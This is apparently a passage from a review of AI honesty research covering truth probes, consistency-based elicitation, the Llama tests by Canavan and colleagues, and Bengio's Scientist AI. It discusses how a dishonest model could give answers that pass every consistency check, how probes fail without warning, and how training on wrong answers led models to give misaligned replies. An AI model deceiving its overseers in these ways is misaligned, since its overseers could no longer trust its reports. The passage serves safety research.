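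As the training answers became more wrong, a truth probe became worse at distinguishing them from correct ones. The multiple-choice test and the probe therefore gave conflicting results, and a developer without the right answers couldn't tell which to trust.

The training also affected models' replies to unrelated questions. Among models trained on wrong maths answers, 4% of these replies were harmful or otherwise misaligned at the mildest level of wrongness, and over 60% were at the most extreme. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on single false facts about recent events. Across 12 such facts, the models that still internally favoured the truth gave the most misaligned replies, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. If training with rewards has the same effect, a grader's learnable mistakes could do more harm than a few wrong answers. But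 these models were trained to imitate written answers, without a grader. An ordinary grader's errors are also probably closer to the mildest level than to the most extreme, where the solutions were nonsensical.

### Do consistent answers have to be true?

Another approach starts without labels. A liar has to work to stay consistent, while true statements are consistent without effort, so developers may be able to find the truth by looking for the most consistent set of answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

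Christiano and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They describe a "look consistent game", in which a dishonest reporter gives answers that pass every check a person can apply. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. A person can also have a consistent but mistaken view of the world. (Peer prediction, which rewards agreement between forecasters, has the same weakness.) Christiano and colleagues still think it quite possible that some check would make the lie much harder to compute than the truth.

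In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several consistency methods and probes under less favourable conditions, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models judged solutions to GSM8K problems, and the researchers added a distraction to solutions chosen at random. When the distraction was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

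The methods failed more clearly on a test with politicians' statements. Each statement had one label for truth and another for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about truth, every method except one group of combined probes found a consistent pattern that matched the political labels more closely than the truth labels.

Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization directly. They fitted a probe to simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did so 67% of the time. Methods trained on the command sequences themselves never exceeded 75% when at least 99% of their examples were safe, as might well be the case in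 real use.

The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed the maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the truth scores varied nearly as much among the opinions as among the solutions.

Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had kept the correct answers. A developer who used the same methods on a question nobody can check would get an answer but no sign if the methods had failed. The study also doesn't show how the methods would do on a model that had learned to deceive, because the Llama models had received no training from graders and had no incentive to hide anything.

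### A predictor that treats truth as a hidden variable

All these methods start with a model that may already have learned to give the answers people want to hear. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design, the Scientist AI, to avoid this from the start. It never receives a reward for what happens after it answers. It is trained to assign each statement the probability that follows from a fixed body of data and some initial assumptions.

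The central idea is to record claims and facts in different forms. If an article states that a drug works, the training data record that the article *claims* the drug works. The plain form, "the drug works", is only for measurements, proofs and the like, and for hidden hypotheses. Whenever someone makes a claim, the system must consider the hypothesis that the claim is true as a possible explanation for it. If many independent sources report the same thing, its truth may be the simplest explanation for all the reports.

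This would let the developer ask "Would an expert say that the program is correct?" to get a human simulator's answer, and "Is the program correct?" to get the system's own opinion. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the system would correctly judge whether the probability of an unobservable statement is within a given range, such as above 90%.

It is hard to ensure that the plain form keeps its meaning, because the training data contain only what people have written, measured or proved. The hidden variable named "the program is correct" could come to stand for "a competent expert would think the program is correct", which might explain the written record just as well. Even a perfect calculation would then give the probability of the wrong thing.

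Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions to prevent this. The first is that facts explain the data more compactly than people's separate opinions do. The second is that the system can learn what the plain form means from measurements and proofs, then apply that meaning to subjects where it has seen neither. They say both assumptions need empirical testing, and their paper contains arguments and proofs but no experiments.

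Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI. Theorem 5.1 seems a poor fit, because no grader marks this system's answers. But the ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2 remains, since the second assumption is itself a form of easy-to-hard generalization. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved eliciting latent knowledge, partly because a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because a system that caused serious harm would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't encourage that.
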